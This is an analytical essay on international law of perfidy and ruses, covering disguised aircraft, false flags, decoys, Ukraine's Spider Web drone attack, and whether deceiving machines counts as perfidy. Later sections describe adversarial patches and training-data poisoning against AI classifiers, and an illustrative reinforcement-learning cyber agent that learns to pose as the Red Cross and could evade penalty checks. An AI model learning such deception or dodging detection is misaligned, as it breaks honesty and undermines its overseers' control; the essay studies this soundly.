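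Steven Lepper, a retired major general and former senior Air Force lawyer, told Savage and colleagues that the disguise was unlawful if it kept the people on the boat from realising that they should flee or surrender. Military manuals give his view some support. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare treats painting civilian markings on a military aircraft as perfidious, and Canada's manual lists such markings as an example of perfidy when a hostile act follows.

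*Perfidious planes?* (2026), on Duke University's Lawfire blog, argues against the charge of perfidy, saying that nobody has produced evidence of the intent it requires. According to the post, the attackers had little to gain from a trick because the boat could neither harm an aircraft nor outrun it. The post also argues that many ordinary military aircraft are versions of civilian models, and that because smugglers fly business jets, a civilian-looking plane might have been one of theirs and no more entitled to protection than the boat. It cites an earlier New York Times article, from September 2025, in which a source said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft stalking them.

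If that source is right, the perfidy charge probably fails on causation, because the disguise fooled nobody and so did not cause the deaths. Intent is harder to establish. Todd Huntley, a retired Navy lawyer, told the New York Times that such an aircraft could have legitimate uses, including hostage rescue, so the paint may predate any plan to attack boats. Whoever picked it for this mission may have wanted the disguise or just needed an aircraft, and only the planning records would show which. The Just Security analysis adds that the forces may have been aiming at the boat and its cargo, with the deaths incidental. That argument is weak, because anyone who fires a missile at a boat full of people expects to kill them, and the second strike killed two survivors in the water.

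The aircraft's transponder was broadcasting a military tail number. Several experts told the New York Times that this made no legal difference, because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it, but *Perfidious planes?* points out that cartels had begun to import scanners for detecting government drones. A machine listening for transponders would have identified the aircraft correctly, while a person looking up might not have, because its appearance was misleading. In the medical convoy scenario, it was the radio signal that was false. Any rule that allows a true signal to excuse a false one would have to specify which observers or sensors count.

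The United States may have broken the rule on aircraft markings even if it did not commit perfidy. The Just Security analysis notes that only military aircraft may carry out attacks, and that British, Canadian and German manuals do not count an unmarked aircraft as military. Proving a breach of this rule does not require proving intent. However, the Harvard experts thought the rule did not apply in conflicts with non-state groups, which is the kind of conflict the administration claims to be in. The Pentagon's own manual also says that markings may sometimes be "superfluous", although a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet required them in combat.

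The military later switched to recognisable aircraft, including Reaper drones, but the strikes have continued. By January 2026, 35 strikes had killed at least 123 people. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported another on 30 November.

### False flags and mechanical fish

Warships have more freedom to disguise themselves than aircraft do. A warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, but must raise its own before it opens fire. It may not pose as a hospital ship, a vessel on a humanitarian mission, a passenger ship carrying civilians or any of several other protected types, but it may approach disguised as an ordinary freighter, which is not one of them. It may not attack while feigning surrender or distress, for example by sending a distress call or putting its crew into life rafts, because the enemy may respond to these signals by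 attempting a rescue.

It can be very hard to establish afterwards which of these tricks a ship used. In 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney came so close to the German raider Kormoran that it lost every advantage it had, and the Germans sank it. Henderson and colleagues report that in 2009 an Australian commission of inquiry devoted 34 pages to theories that Kormoran had used perfidy, and found no evidence for any of them. For decades theorists had insisted that nothing else could explain what happened. They suggested that Kormoran had flown a Norwegian flag, pretended to surrender, faked an emergency or used a merchant ship's secret call sign, and then fired without revealing its identity.

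Someone or something must change an uncrewed vessel's flag before it fires. If software controls both the flag and the gun, firing before the flag is changed turns a lawful ruse into a breach. Flags also mean little when ships fight beyond sight of one another, and Henderson and colleagues concede that the old rule is of limited help there. The ban on feigned distress is easier to apply to uncrewed vessels. A robot boat has no crew to put into life rafts, but it can transmit a distress call, and an operator who used a false call to lure a rescue ship and kill its sailors would commit perfidy just as a captain would.

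An uncrewed craft controlled by a warship shares the warship's legal status, but one controlled by a team on shore may count as a vessel in its own right, in which case Henderson and colleagues would require proper markings and uniformed military operators. Markings are of little use on a craft that travels underwater. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, in service since 1979, waits beneath the surface and launches a torpedo when it recognises an enemy vessel's sound. Its software determines when it attacks, but the people who laid it chose to hide it, and hiding it does not mislead the enemy about anyone's legal status.

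In December 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, a fish-shaped craft about five feet long that swims by moving its tail from side to side. The Navy intended it for surveillance and for inspecting friendly hulls. An armed version would raise the same question as the armed bird. Henderson and colleagues ask whether the disguise is a deliberate effort to win the enemy's confidence in the craft's legal status or merely exploits his failure to notice it. A sailor ignores a fish because fish do not attack ships, so the disguise is close to camouflage. The answer would be different for a craft shaped like an occupied life raft, because the law would require the sailor to hold his fire.

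### Robots, mannequins and wooden launchers on land

Land vehicles need no markings, so an army may send out an unmarked robot truck or a robot that looks like a mule. Henderson and colleagues propose an exception for robots with a broadly human form. They argue that the law should require such a robot to wear something like the uniform of the force that deploys it, whenever a soldier would have to wear one. Unmarked human-shaped machines would endanger civilians, they argue, because troops who had been attacked by them would start to distrust every human figure without a uniform. The crew of any ground robot must also wear uniform, since soldiers in land vehicles have never been exempt.

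Most deception on land is much cruder. William Biggerstaff, a military professor at the US Naval War College, described Ukraine's efforts in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022). Ukrainian troops near Kharkiv strapped uniformed mannequins with fake rifles to trees. Elsewhere, scarecrows with mock anti-aircraft missiles worried Russian pilots. Ukraine also built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. They looked almost real from the Russian drones searching for the launchers, and Russian warships fired cruise missiles at them. Biggerstaff notes that Russia claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had supplied, though he does not say how many missiles were wasted on the copies.

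He considers all of this clearly lawful. The drones that found the wooden launchers only collected images, and the decoys deceived the people or software that interpreted them.

In 2008, the Colombian government rescued hostages from the FARC guerrillas using a white helicopter and a cover story that an international humanitarian organisation was running the operation. The people who planned the rescue deliberately claimed protection. Henderson and colleagues cite it as one of the episodes that sustain the debate about perfidy. However, the rescue took place in a civil war, and the legal debate about it concerned the capture of rebel leaders, where the ban on perfidy is least settled.

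### Drones in cargo trucks

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small quadcopters launched from inside Russia. *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (Robert Lawless, Lieber Institute, 2025) describes the attack in detail. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drone parts across the border, assembled the drones and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins that looked like ordinary freight. Russian lorry drivers, apparently unaware of what they were carrying, took the cabins to petrol stations and lay-bys near the bases. The SBU then opened the roofs by remote control, and the drones flew out. The lorries later exploded, apparently to preserve secrecy.

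Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, worth about $7 billion. The independently confirmed figure is much lower. The Express Tribune's *Untangling the Spider’s Web of Ukraine* reports that the BBC used satellite images to confirm that at least four long-range bombers were destroyed at one base, Belaya. That is a minimum for one site, so it does not disprove the Ukrainian total. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* lists Ivanovo as another of the bases. It is some 700 kilometres from Ukraine and is the main station for Russia's scarce A-50 radar aircraft.

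Accounts of the Spiderweb attack differ on how autonomous it was. According to Lawless, pilots first flew the quadcopters manually over Russian mobile phone networks, and software took over when some of them lost their signal. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports the SBU's description, in which those drones continued along programmed routes with the help of AI algorithms and then set off their warheads automatically at designated targets. A Lawfare article describes the attack as under long-range human control and treats a fully autonomous strike as still to come.

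These accounts are consistent if the software was a fallback. They do not establish how many drones finished the flight without a pilot, or whether the software recognised a bomber or flew to a stored position. Lawless says only that AI "likely played a supporting role" in targeting. In either case, people had picked the bases in advance. The SBU's planners chose the trucks, cabins and lay-bys used in the deception, which was over by the time the software took control.

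### Bartels and Heller on disguised weapons

The trucks, like the killing of Imad Mughniyah in Damascus, raise the question of whether disguising a weapon as a civilian object can be perfidious. Rogier Bartels argues that it can in *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy*, published by Just Security. Because he doubts that the law of armed conflict applied in Damascus, he considers a hypothetical case in which two states are at war and regular soldiers kill an enemy combatant by remotely detonating a bomb fitted to what looks like a civilian SUV.

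Bartels starts from the text of Article 37, which refers to any protection under the law of armed conflict and gives a non-exhaustive list of examples. The law protects civilian cars as well as civilians. In his view, soldiers who build a bomb into a car and leave it looking ordinary have committed a positive act that invites the belief that it is a civilian car. They chose it because their target would not have walked past an enemy army vehicle. A bomb in an ambulance would clearly be perfidious, and Bartels sees no reason to treat an ordinary car differently when the law protects both.

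He cites the American military prosecution of Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi over a car bomb that hit a bus carrying German soldiers. Prosecutors worded the charge in terms of misplaced confidence that the car was protected. He also points to Iraq, where insurgents hid bombs in civilian objects and the resulting loss of trust harmed civilians. One American aviation commander there described routinely attacking planters, rubbish piles and vehicles outside people's homes.

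Kevin Jon Heller argues in Just Security's *No, Disguising Military Equipment As Civilian Objects to Help Kill Isn’t Perfidy* that if an enemy were entitled to assume that no attack would come from a civilian object, tactics that everyone accepts would be perfidious. Soldiers in a city lie in ambush behind a burned-out school bus or the fence of a private business. Camouflage is meant to persuade an enemy that nothing military is nearby. A treaty on mines allows armies to lay them in towns where ground combat is under way or about to begin, even though a soldier may believe that a street there is safe to cross.

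Bartels tried to distinguish urban ambushes from those in open country. Heller answers that the distinction fails because the ICRC also counts the natural environment as a civilian object, so a hedge has the same status as a house. He suspects that the Damascus setting distorts people's judgement. A Mercedes on a quiet suburban street seems like it should be safe, while no soldier in Fallujah would walk casually past an overturned Mazda. The law nevertheless treats the two cars alike. He makes an exception for objects with special protection, such as ambulances.

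In Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy, Part II*, Bartels objects that the law does distinguish human surroundings from natural ones, since commanders count a house as collateral damage but not a hedge. He adds that an ambush is lawful only if the soldiers wear uniform. He also argues that the law should forbid weapons disguised as civilian objects even if it does not now.

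Heller's main point holds, although some of his comparisons are loose (a soldier behind a fence uses it as cover and does not pass off a weapon as a fence). Looking harmless, as a parked car does, is not the same as claiming legal protection. But a guard who lets a taxi approach a checkpoint may be holding his fire because the law protects the people inside. Bartels cites a case in which an Iraqi soldier reportedly posed as a taxi driver and blew up himself and four Americans. That attacker feigned civilian status in person, so the case lends little support to a rule about empty cars.

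The dispute may make no difference in the case of the Ukrainian trucks, because Lawless describes wrecked aircraft but doesn't mention any Russian dead or wounded. Article 37 does not cover damage to property, so if nobody was hurt, Ukraine did not breach it on either man's reading, even though Ukraine puts the loss in the billions.

Suppose instead that a mechanic died beside one of the bombers. Bartels could then argue that the SBU built the cabins to resemble ordinary cargo, which invites trust more elaborately than a bomb in a spare wheel does. But the quadcopters carried out the attack after leaving the trucks and crossing open ground in plain view, where the guards were free to shoot them. *Perfidious planes?* cites the law professor Michael Schmitt for the view that an attacker who makes his status clear only moments beforehand may still escape the charge. Any Russian who had noticed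 the trucks earlier would most likely have taken them for freight and thought no more about them. Heller's position is therefore stronger on these facts, and the trucks resemble cover for an ambush. Whether the quadcopters carried Ukrainian markings is missing from the account. If they did not, the unsettled rule on small armed drones matters more to the legality of the attack than perfidy does.

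Lawless leaves the perfidy question to others and makes the broader point that the law strictly limits how armies may use civilians, for instance as human shields, but has no equivalent rule for civilian objects. Soldiers who commandeer a van make it a lawful target but commit no offence, and the Pentagon's manual states this. Lawless expects armies to use civilian objects more often, because drones and satellites have left them few other ways to hide. Ukraine's attack raises a separate problem because it used civilian drivers as well as their trucks. It also burdens people who had no part in it because, as the Lawfare article observes, Russia must now regard any shipping container as a possible launcher.

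### False electronic signals and deepfakes

The same logic applies to electronic disguises, though it is less certain what counts as a sign. Henderson and colleagues accept that labelling a military website or network address as civilian in order to kill would be perfidious, but that leaving it unlabelled or routing an attack through an ordinary civilian network would not. They discuss an example from another lawyer, Blaise Cathcart, in which one side alters the enemy's targeting database so that a headquarters appears as a hospital. They consider this perfidy if the headquarters directs attacks that kill. If it only manages supplies, the act may break no rule unless the database marks hospitals with the red cross itself, because the emblem rules cover protected signs and the word "hospital" alone may not be one.

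Real cases are hard to document. *Scenario 15*, a legal exercise on cyber deception from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists Operation Orchard as an example. In this 2007 operation, Israeli aircraft struck a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Press reports said that Israeli forces had blinded Syrian radars or fed them a false picture. Israel acknowledged the strike only in 2018 and has not confirmed how its aircraft got through. Making the radars show an empty sky would be a ruse, because it would not lead Syrian forces to believe that anyone had legal protection from attack.

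On 16 March 2022, hackers posted a deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. In it, a fabricated President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The station reported the intrusion and Zelensky quickly dismissed the video, but nobody has publicly established who made it. Software generated the face and voice, while people presumably chose the message and when to release it. Under Article 37, a false order to stop fighting is misinformation and therefore a ruse. It would have been perfidy if the video had also promised safety to soldiers who surrendered and its makers had intended from the start to shoot them.

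## Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

The people who made the Zelensky deepfake were trying to change what soldiers believed. Article 37 is worded for a target who holds beliefs, since it refers to an adversary's confidence and to what he is led to believe. Neither term obviously applies to a targeting system that withholds fire when it reads a false medical transponder code. But whoever sent the code still gains a few minutes without being shot at, as he would have by raising a false white flag.

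### The commander's pacemaker

The standard example comes from the first edition of NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), which describes a hypothetical attack on an enemy commander with a pacemaker. The attackers write malware that falsely identifies itself as coming from a legitimate medical source. The enemy's network accepts the false credentials without anyone on the commander's side seeing them, and the malware disrupts the pacemaker and gives him a heart attack.

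Most of the experts thought this was perfidy, because the attackers had betrayed the confidence of the enemy's computer system. The rest held that confidence "presupposes human involvement", so interfering with a machine's processes falls outside the rule unless it also affects what a person perceives. The 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, repeats the example and the split. Its introduction stresses that it is not an official document and that the experts acted in a personal capacity. The majority view therefore has only as much authority as its reasoning, and the majority gave very little, asserting that the system's confidence had been betrayed without explaining how a computer system can have confidence.

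In a variation on this example from CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, attackers pose as a medical provider, take over the remote control of a diabetic commander's insulin pump and give him a fatal overdose. They have feigned a protected status and killed an enemy combatant, so whether this is perfidy depends on what "confidence" means. *Scenario 15* sets out both answers without choosing between them.

Both camps agree that a unit commits perfidy if it emails a false offer of surrender and ambushes the troops who come to accept it. Although computers carry the message, an officer reads it, believes it and sends the troops. The camps disagree only about cases in which no person believes the lie at any stage.

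The pacemaker example is a poor test of those cases. A soldier who respects a white flag holds his fire because the law obliges him to. The pacemaker was not about to attack anyone, and it accepted the malware because the credentials matched. But the weapon-control system in the convoy scenario withheld a strike because its designers had programmed it to spare medical vehicles. Someone could reject the majority's verdict on the pacemaker and still think the convoy attack was perfidious.

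### Price's case for requiring a human

Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, defended the minority view in 2020, starting from the treaty's wording. Price argued that an adversary can be one soldier, a unit or a whole armed force, but always consists of people. An enemy can kill, injure or capture people, whereas it can only damage or seize a computer. Computers also hold no beliefs about legal protection, and even if they reached conclusions about it, the commander would remain responsible for the decision. Price finds the same assumption in American military commission law and in the Rome Statute's elements of crimes, which both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

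The reference to persons is strong evidence about criminal liability but weaker evidence about what the treaty prohibits. The Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and bars them from extending crimes by analogy, so the International Criminal Court would struggle to convict someone who had deceived only software. But a state can breach the Protocol through conduct that is not a crime under the Statute, such as capturing enemy soldiers by feigning a truce.

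Price also gives four reasons why states should not widen the rule:

- Computers do not need its protection. Other rules already protect medical networks and civilian systems from attack, and so protect the people who depend on them.
- Existing rules already cover lies that reach a person, as well as the misuse of recognised emblems.
- A computer has no confidence to betray. The pacemaker's software had no choice about accepting a file that met its conditions. Making it log "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status" would not change how it worked.
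- A wider rule would not serve the purposes of the existing one, which are to keep a route to peace open and to protect people outside the fighting. It would only encourage armies to trust their own equipment.

The practical side of Price's third reason is the most persuasive part. A soldier can hide against a city wall without pretending to be a civilian, but malware can only hide among other code, nearly all of it civilian. He cites an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications travel over civilian networks. If fooling a computer about civilian status were enough for perfidy, almost any concealed cyber weapon that killed someone might qualify. He expects states would ignore such a rule.

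Price's comparison with passwords is less convincing. The law lets a force use its enemy's passwords and codes because armies can be expected to guard them, and Price thinks they should guard their computers in the same way. But he also explains that flags, uniforms and emblems deserve more protection because they cannot work if an army conceals them or keeps changing them. The same is true of a medical transponder code, which protects an ambulance only if every enemy can recognise it.

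Price tests his position on three versions of the pacemaker attack. In the first, the device installs the false update automatically. In the second, the patient must approve the update on his phone, and the attackers trick him into approving it. In the third, the patient could have chosen to approve updates himself, but the malware changes the setting so that he is not asked. All three attacks can kill him, but on Price's reading only the second is perfidy, because only it deceives him. Price concedes that this seems arbitrary. He replies that the wrong in perfidy is the deception, and that killing a combatant without deceiving anyone does not make people's word less credible. His reading still treats an attacker who disables the human check more leniently than one who tries to deceive the person doing the checking.

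### Reliance without belief

White, Kwik and Velenczei reach the opposite conclusion in their 2026 Lieber Institute article. They propose that a machine relies on a signal of protection if the signal makes it hold back an attack, regardless of what, if anything, it believes. This can be called *functional reliance*.

Their definition of perfidy between machines has four parts. One side simulates a sign of protection. It designs the deception to exploit how the enemy's system recognises things. The enemy's system responds as the law requires, for example by withholding fire or rerouting forces. The deceiver then exploits that response to harm people. The intent must still be human, so the definition leaves out forbidden tricks that a machine finds by itself.

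White, Kwik and Velenczei argue from the purpose of the rule against perfidy, which they take to be keeping signals of protection reliable enough for armies to act on. A wounded man in the next ambulance is in the same danger whether a gunner has stopped trusting the signal or a software classifier no longer classifies it as a sign of protection.

White, Kwik and Velenczei's main argument is the compliance paradox, which holds that the better a machine respects protected status, the easier it is to exploit. They think the weakness lies in following rules consistently. Human gunners differ from one another and from day to day, but if a machine applies its rule the same way every time, an enemy can probe it until he knows which signal stops it from firing. They see some force in the opposing view that machines should be harder to trick than people because machines feel no pity at the sight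 of a wounded enemy.

Price saw the same danger. He imagined combatants wearing "adversarial stickers" that an autonomous weapon would read as a red cross but that people could not perceive, and accepted that armies might respond by relaxing their machines' standards. He proposed extending the ban on misusing emblems to images that a machine would mistake for an emblem. Both sides want the law to forbid such stickers, but they disagree about which rule should do so and whether existing law already does.

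The paradox gives states a reason to want a prohibition, but it does not prove that they have adopted one. Treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in light of the treaty's purpose, and "lead him to believe" is difficult to apply to software. The functional view is more persuasive when it focuses on the people behind the machine. White, Kwik and Velenczei say that the law should treat machines that stand in for human decisions as extensions of those decisions. Suppose an officer programs a weapon to spare any vehicle that sends the medical code, because she expects the enemy not to abuse it. Attackers who send the code falsely betray her trust even if she is asleep when their convoy arrives. Price could answer that she never believed anything about this particular convoy. The question is then whether general trust in a signal is enough, or whether someone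 must believe the signal on the occasion when it is false. Article 37 does not settle this, although its wording more naturally fits a belief about a particular case.

Two of the three authors had recently favoured the stricter reading. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considered treating a weapon as an extension of its user's will, but preferred the view that the adversary must be human, because machines "cannot be fooled into anything". In August 2025 Velenczei, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible" on current understandings. She thought the rule would apply more easily to a remotely operated system, because it has a human operator to deceive. She also noted an emerging debate about whether the law should recognise a machine's functional decisions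 as a kind of belief. Ten months later she and her co-authors argued that existing law already covers the deliberate case. No treaty had changed in the meantime, so they were evidently giving more weight to the rule's purpose relative to its wording.

### Which tricks against a classifier are ruses

Kwik's 2024 article is more useful for separating ruses from perfidy, whichever reading is right. It deals with countermeasures that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier identified as a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, even when they rotated it. They did this without altering the classifier, by giving the turtle a surface pattern that the software associated with rifles. An attacker with some access to the training data can also *poison* it, so that the finished system makes a mistake the attacker has chosen,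 such as treating anyone in sunglasses as a civilian.

Kwik regards most such countermeasures as ruses, like smokescreens against laser-guided bombs. The exceptions depend on what the system misclassifies its target as. Suppose soldiers sew a patch onto their uniforms that stops an enemy weapon from firing at them. If the weapon fails to detect them, the patch is arguably camouflage. If it classifies them as civilians, they may have feigned protected status, and if it classifies them as Red Cross staff, they may also have misused the emblem.

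A machine may also hold its fire for reasons unrelated to legal protection. In another part of CCDCOE's scenario, attackers hack the enemy's force-tracking system and swap the symbols for the two sides. Enemy pilots receive conflicting information about who is where and suspend their attack, and the troops they were supposed to support suffer heavy casualties. CCDCOE finds no perfidy, because the law of armed conflict does not protect soldiers from fire by their own side. It leaves open whether the symbols count as enemy emblems, whose use Article 39 restricts. A patch that made a weapon classify enemy troops as friendly would not be perfidy either, since it would make no claim to legal protection.

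The soldiers wearing the patch may not know which label it produces, because they rarely have access to the enemy's software. Kwik therefore separates a *specific* false negative, which forces the system to output a protected label, from an *agnostic* one, which works with any label except "soldier". Intent to abuse the law is easier to establish in the specific case. An engineer who tests a hundred patterns on a copy of the enemy's model and keeps the one it labels "civilian" has chosen to feign civilian status. If another engineer knows only that a pattern stops the gun, he has not made that choice, even if the gun's records later show the "civilian" label. He would lose that excuse if he learned why the pattern worked and kept using it.

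Soldiers who use a false civilian label only to retreat past a gun have at most committed what Watts calls simple perfidy.

Kwik also considers a trick that makes a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that it cancels a strike as disproportionate. He doubts that this is human shielding, because it puts no real civilian in danger. On the functional view, it could still be perfidy if the people in the compound used the pause to kill, since the weapon would have held back to give the supposed civilians the protection the law requires.

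Countermeasures that make a weapon fire at the wrong target are not perfidious, because they do not exploit anyone's restraint, but they may be unlawful for another reason. In one of Kwik's examples, a force hands out bags at a market, and the pattern on the bags causes an enemy gun turret to shoot the people carrying them. He argues that whoever designs such a trick is responsible for the attack if the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

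### A flag, a code, a sticker and a burst of noise

Velenczei takes an example from William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who helped edit the first Tallinn Manual. An army programs a weapon to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, and the enemy abuses that restraint to attack the army's personnel. This is perfidy on the functional view, but on Price's view it depends on whether any soldier also saw the flag and believed it. The disagreement has limited effect here because Article 38 prohibits raising a flag of truce to gain an advantage in an attack, whether a person or a machine sees it.

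Signals that only machines can read are harder to classify. Each of the next three cases takes place in a war between two states that have joined the Protocol. No person on the defending side sees the signal, and the attack that follows kills some of the defenders.

**A false medical transponder code** is the clearest case for White, Kwik and Velenczei, who would call it perfidy. Price would not, though he presumably would if an operator had read "medical convoy" on a screen and agreed to hold fire. On his reading, whether the transmission is perfidious depends on whether the defenders had a person at the screen, which the attackers may have no way of knowing. Article 38 again narrows the gap between the two views, because it forbids misuse of the radio and radar transponder signals that an annex to the Protocol provides for identifying medical transports. It is less certain that the article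 covers a newer humanitarian code or a forged entry in a digital registry. Price reports that the Tallinn experts could not agree whether a false "@icrc.org" email address counted as misuse.

On the functional view, using a sticker that makes a classifier see a protected object is perfidy if the attackers designed the sticker to do that. Price finds no perfidy, and he proposed amending the emblem rules because they do not clearly cover a red cross that no human can see. His amendment would not cover a sticker that makes an armed truck look like a civilian car, because civilian cars carry no emblem. The disagreement between Bartels and Heller over disguised objects would also arise here, but with better evidence. Nobody can be sure whether a passer-by ignored a parked car because the law protected it or because it looked harmless, whereas a weapon's software may record which rule made it hold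 fire.

An attacker could use noise that means nothing to a human but makes the enemy's system treat his vehicles as protected. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that he has invited confidence if he engineered the noise to have this effect, even though he sent no recognisable signal. If Price is right, this is not perfidy, and since it is also hard to see how it misuses a recognised sign, it would be ordinary electronic warfare.

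The argument from purpose is also weaker for noise than for the code. A false medical code makes the codes that real ambulances send harder to trust. No ambulance sends random noise, so once the defenders discover that noise fooled their classifier, they can train it to reject the noise and keep trusting genuine codes. The wounded would suffer if the defenders never discovered this and became suspicious of every medical convoy, which could easily happen with a signal that people cannot interpret.

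Noise also makes intent harder to prove. The attackers can say they were only trying to jam the enemy's sensors, which is lawful. To refute them, investigators would need the transmitting system or its design records, and would have to show that someone selected the signal because it produced a medical label.

### What each reading would change

If perfidy requires a deceived human, the rule will protect an army less as it automates more of its defences. A commander could restore some protection by having a person read and act on each classification, but that would slow the defence down. She could also set the machine to require stronger evidence before it spares anyone, but that would put real medics and civilians at greater risk. The rules on emblems, flags of truce and neutral signs would still apply, as would the duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and to take constant care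 to spare civilians. None of these would clearly forbid one side from sending a false offer of surrender as data to the other's autonomous weapon, with no flag and no human reader.

If functional reliance is enough, the rule may cover too much. Neil Rowe's *Cyber Perfidy* defines cyber perfidy broadly, as feigning civilian software, hardware or data as a step towards harming an adversary, and gives Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a good example. That definition would cover most of the cyber weapons Price worries about. Functional reliance is much narrower and would exclude Stuxnet, which passed itself off as ordinary software but did not cause any machine to hold back an attack, and which damaged equipment without any reported deaths.

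A functional rule would also not prohibit the usual cyber ruses. NATO CCDCOE's first manual lists dummy computer systems that simulate nonexistent forces, false computer identifiers, bogus orders in the enemy commander's name and the use of enemy passwords. None of these involves a claim to legal protection. The experts disagreed about a military computer that uses a ".com" address to look commercial. Most thought this unlawful if it put civilians at greater risk, while the others thought that only the perfidy rule mattered. Under a functional rule, using that address would be perfidious only if it caused an enemy system to spare the computer as a civilian one and the deceivers used the respite to kill.

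### What could settle the question

States could settle the dispute by amending the treaty or through consistent practice that they regard as legally required. The American and Rome Statute definitions support Price's view, but their drafters were defining crimes by people against people, so their not mentioning software is weak evidence that they decided to exclude it. Price wrote in 2020 that states had not used cyber capabilities in armed conflict enough to form norms about their treacherous use. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* predicted little dramatic change in the law of cyber operations this year, because states remain reluctant to clarify it.

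A military manual that took a position on deceiving software would be useful evidence, particularly if several countries adopted the same position. A state's reaction to a real incident would also be useful. If a government complained that an enemy had perfidiously deceived its automated defences, the enemy's reply would matter as much as the complaint. If the accused state denied sending the false signal, the legal question would remain open. If it admitted sending the signal but said that only humans can be victims of perfidy, it would be agreeing with Price.

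States may instead avoid part of the dispute by creating a machine-readable protective sign. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark medical and humanitarian systems as protected. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* reports that an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference has encouraged the work, and that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has set up a working group on the technical side. A technical standard does not bind armies by itself. But if states gave the digital emblem the same legal status as the red cross, forging it would be unlawful whether a person or a machine read it, and whether or not anyone died. Hospitals and aid convoys would benefit most. A farmer or a soldier trying to surrender to a drone would have no emblem, so it would still be unclear whether an enemy who imitated them had deceived anyone.

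## Responsibility when a system learns a forbidden deception

Someone who forges a digital emblem or waves a false white flag normally knows what the sign means. Perfidy depends on that knowledge, because Article 37 requires an intent to betray. A system that learns by trial and error could produce the same false sign without anyone choosing it. White, Kwik and Velenczei's definition of perfidy between machines excludes such cases. Kwik had already examined them with Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, in the Lieber Institute article about software that poses as the Red Cross.

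### How a reward can lead to a red cross

One example is a cyber defence agent, which armed forces want because human defenders are scarce and automated attacks are fast. Designers can train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for meeting a goal such as minimising successful attacks.

Kwik and Wiese suggest that, besides learning from past attacks that hackers tend to spare Red Cross systems, the agent might process some of the many web pages that say Red Cross status gives "protection". These agents commonly set up honeypots, which are fake systems that draw attackers away from real ones. A honeypot can imitate another organisation's servers, so the agent would already have the tools for the disguise.

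An invented example shows how the reward works. A military network faces 100 attacks a month, 60 from an enemy force that spares the Red Cross and 40 from criminals who attack anyone. The agent loses one point for each attack that reaches a real server and five points a month for running any disguise. An ordinary decoy, such as a fake supply database, diverts 30 attacks. If the agent poses as the Red Cross, the enemy force calls off nine in ten of its attacks but the criminals continue, so 46 attacks get through. The last three columns show what happens when the designers prohibit the Red Cross disguise, either with a 200-point penalty whenever a check catches it or with a block that makes it unavailable.

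| Expected monthly reward (illustrative numbers) | No prohibition | Penalty, 10% chance of detection | Penalty, 20% chance of detection | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest posture | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Ordinary decoy | −75 | −75 | −75 | −75 |
| Red Cross identity | −51 | −71 | −91 | Not available |
| Choice the agent learns | Red Cross identity | Red Cross identity | Ordinary decoy | Ordinary decoy |

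The agent does not start with these figures. It keeps an estimate of what each posture earns and corrects it after every trial, for example by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

If the estimate for the Red Cross identity starts at −100, one month with a reward of −51 raises it to −95.1, and repeated trials bring it close to −51. The agent needs no information about what a red cross means or why the attacks stopped.

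The disguise raises the agent's reward only because the enemy respects the law. If the enemy attacked Red Cross systems as readily as any others, the disguise would earn −105, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent would therefore learn the trick from its rewards only if it met opponents, live or simulated, who refrain from attacking Red Cross systems. It would also need to be free to choose its own false identities. Kwik and Wiese call the agent's choice "mathematically straightforward", which is fair once those conditions hold.

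A penalty works only if the check catches the disguise often enough. In the example, the Red Cross identity remains the best choice until the chance of detection passes 12 per cent. A penalty can also push the agent towards versions of the disguise that the check misses, since those still earn the full reward. A block is more reliable. Kwik and Wiese suggest additional human-supervised training to limit which domains, signs and network addresses an agent may imitate, while leaving it free to devise other decoys. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, partly because the agent has so many possible actions. A block covers only what its designers thought to list, so an agent that cannot display the emblem might still learn to copy an aid organisation's traffic patterns.

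### The law on each disguise

Kwik and Wiese argue that displaying a false red cross is unlawful even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw it. They cite a commentary on the Protocol which says that improper use breaches Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated". That phrase is about whether the deception succeeded, not whether anyone intended it, but the wording of the article supports their conclusion. Article 38 prohibits only deliberate misuse of signs such as the cultural property emblem, but any improper use of the red cross. A state whose agent learned to display a red cross would therefore be in breach, but it might not be if the agent had learned to display the cultural property emblem.

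Misusing the emblem is a breach whether it deceives a person or an attacking program. A fake web page that displays a red cross is plainly misuse. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a false email address is too, and the same doubt applies to network addresses and metadata that only suggest a connection with the Red Cross.

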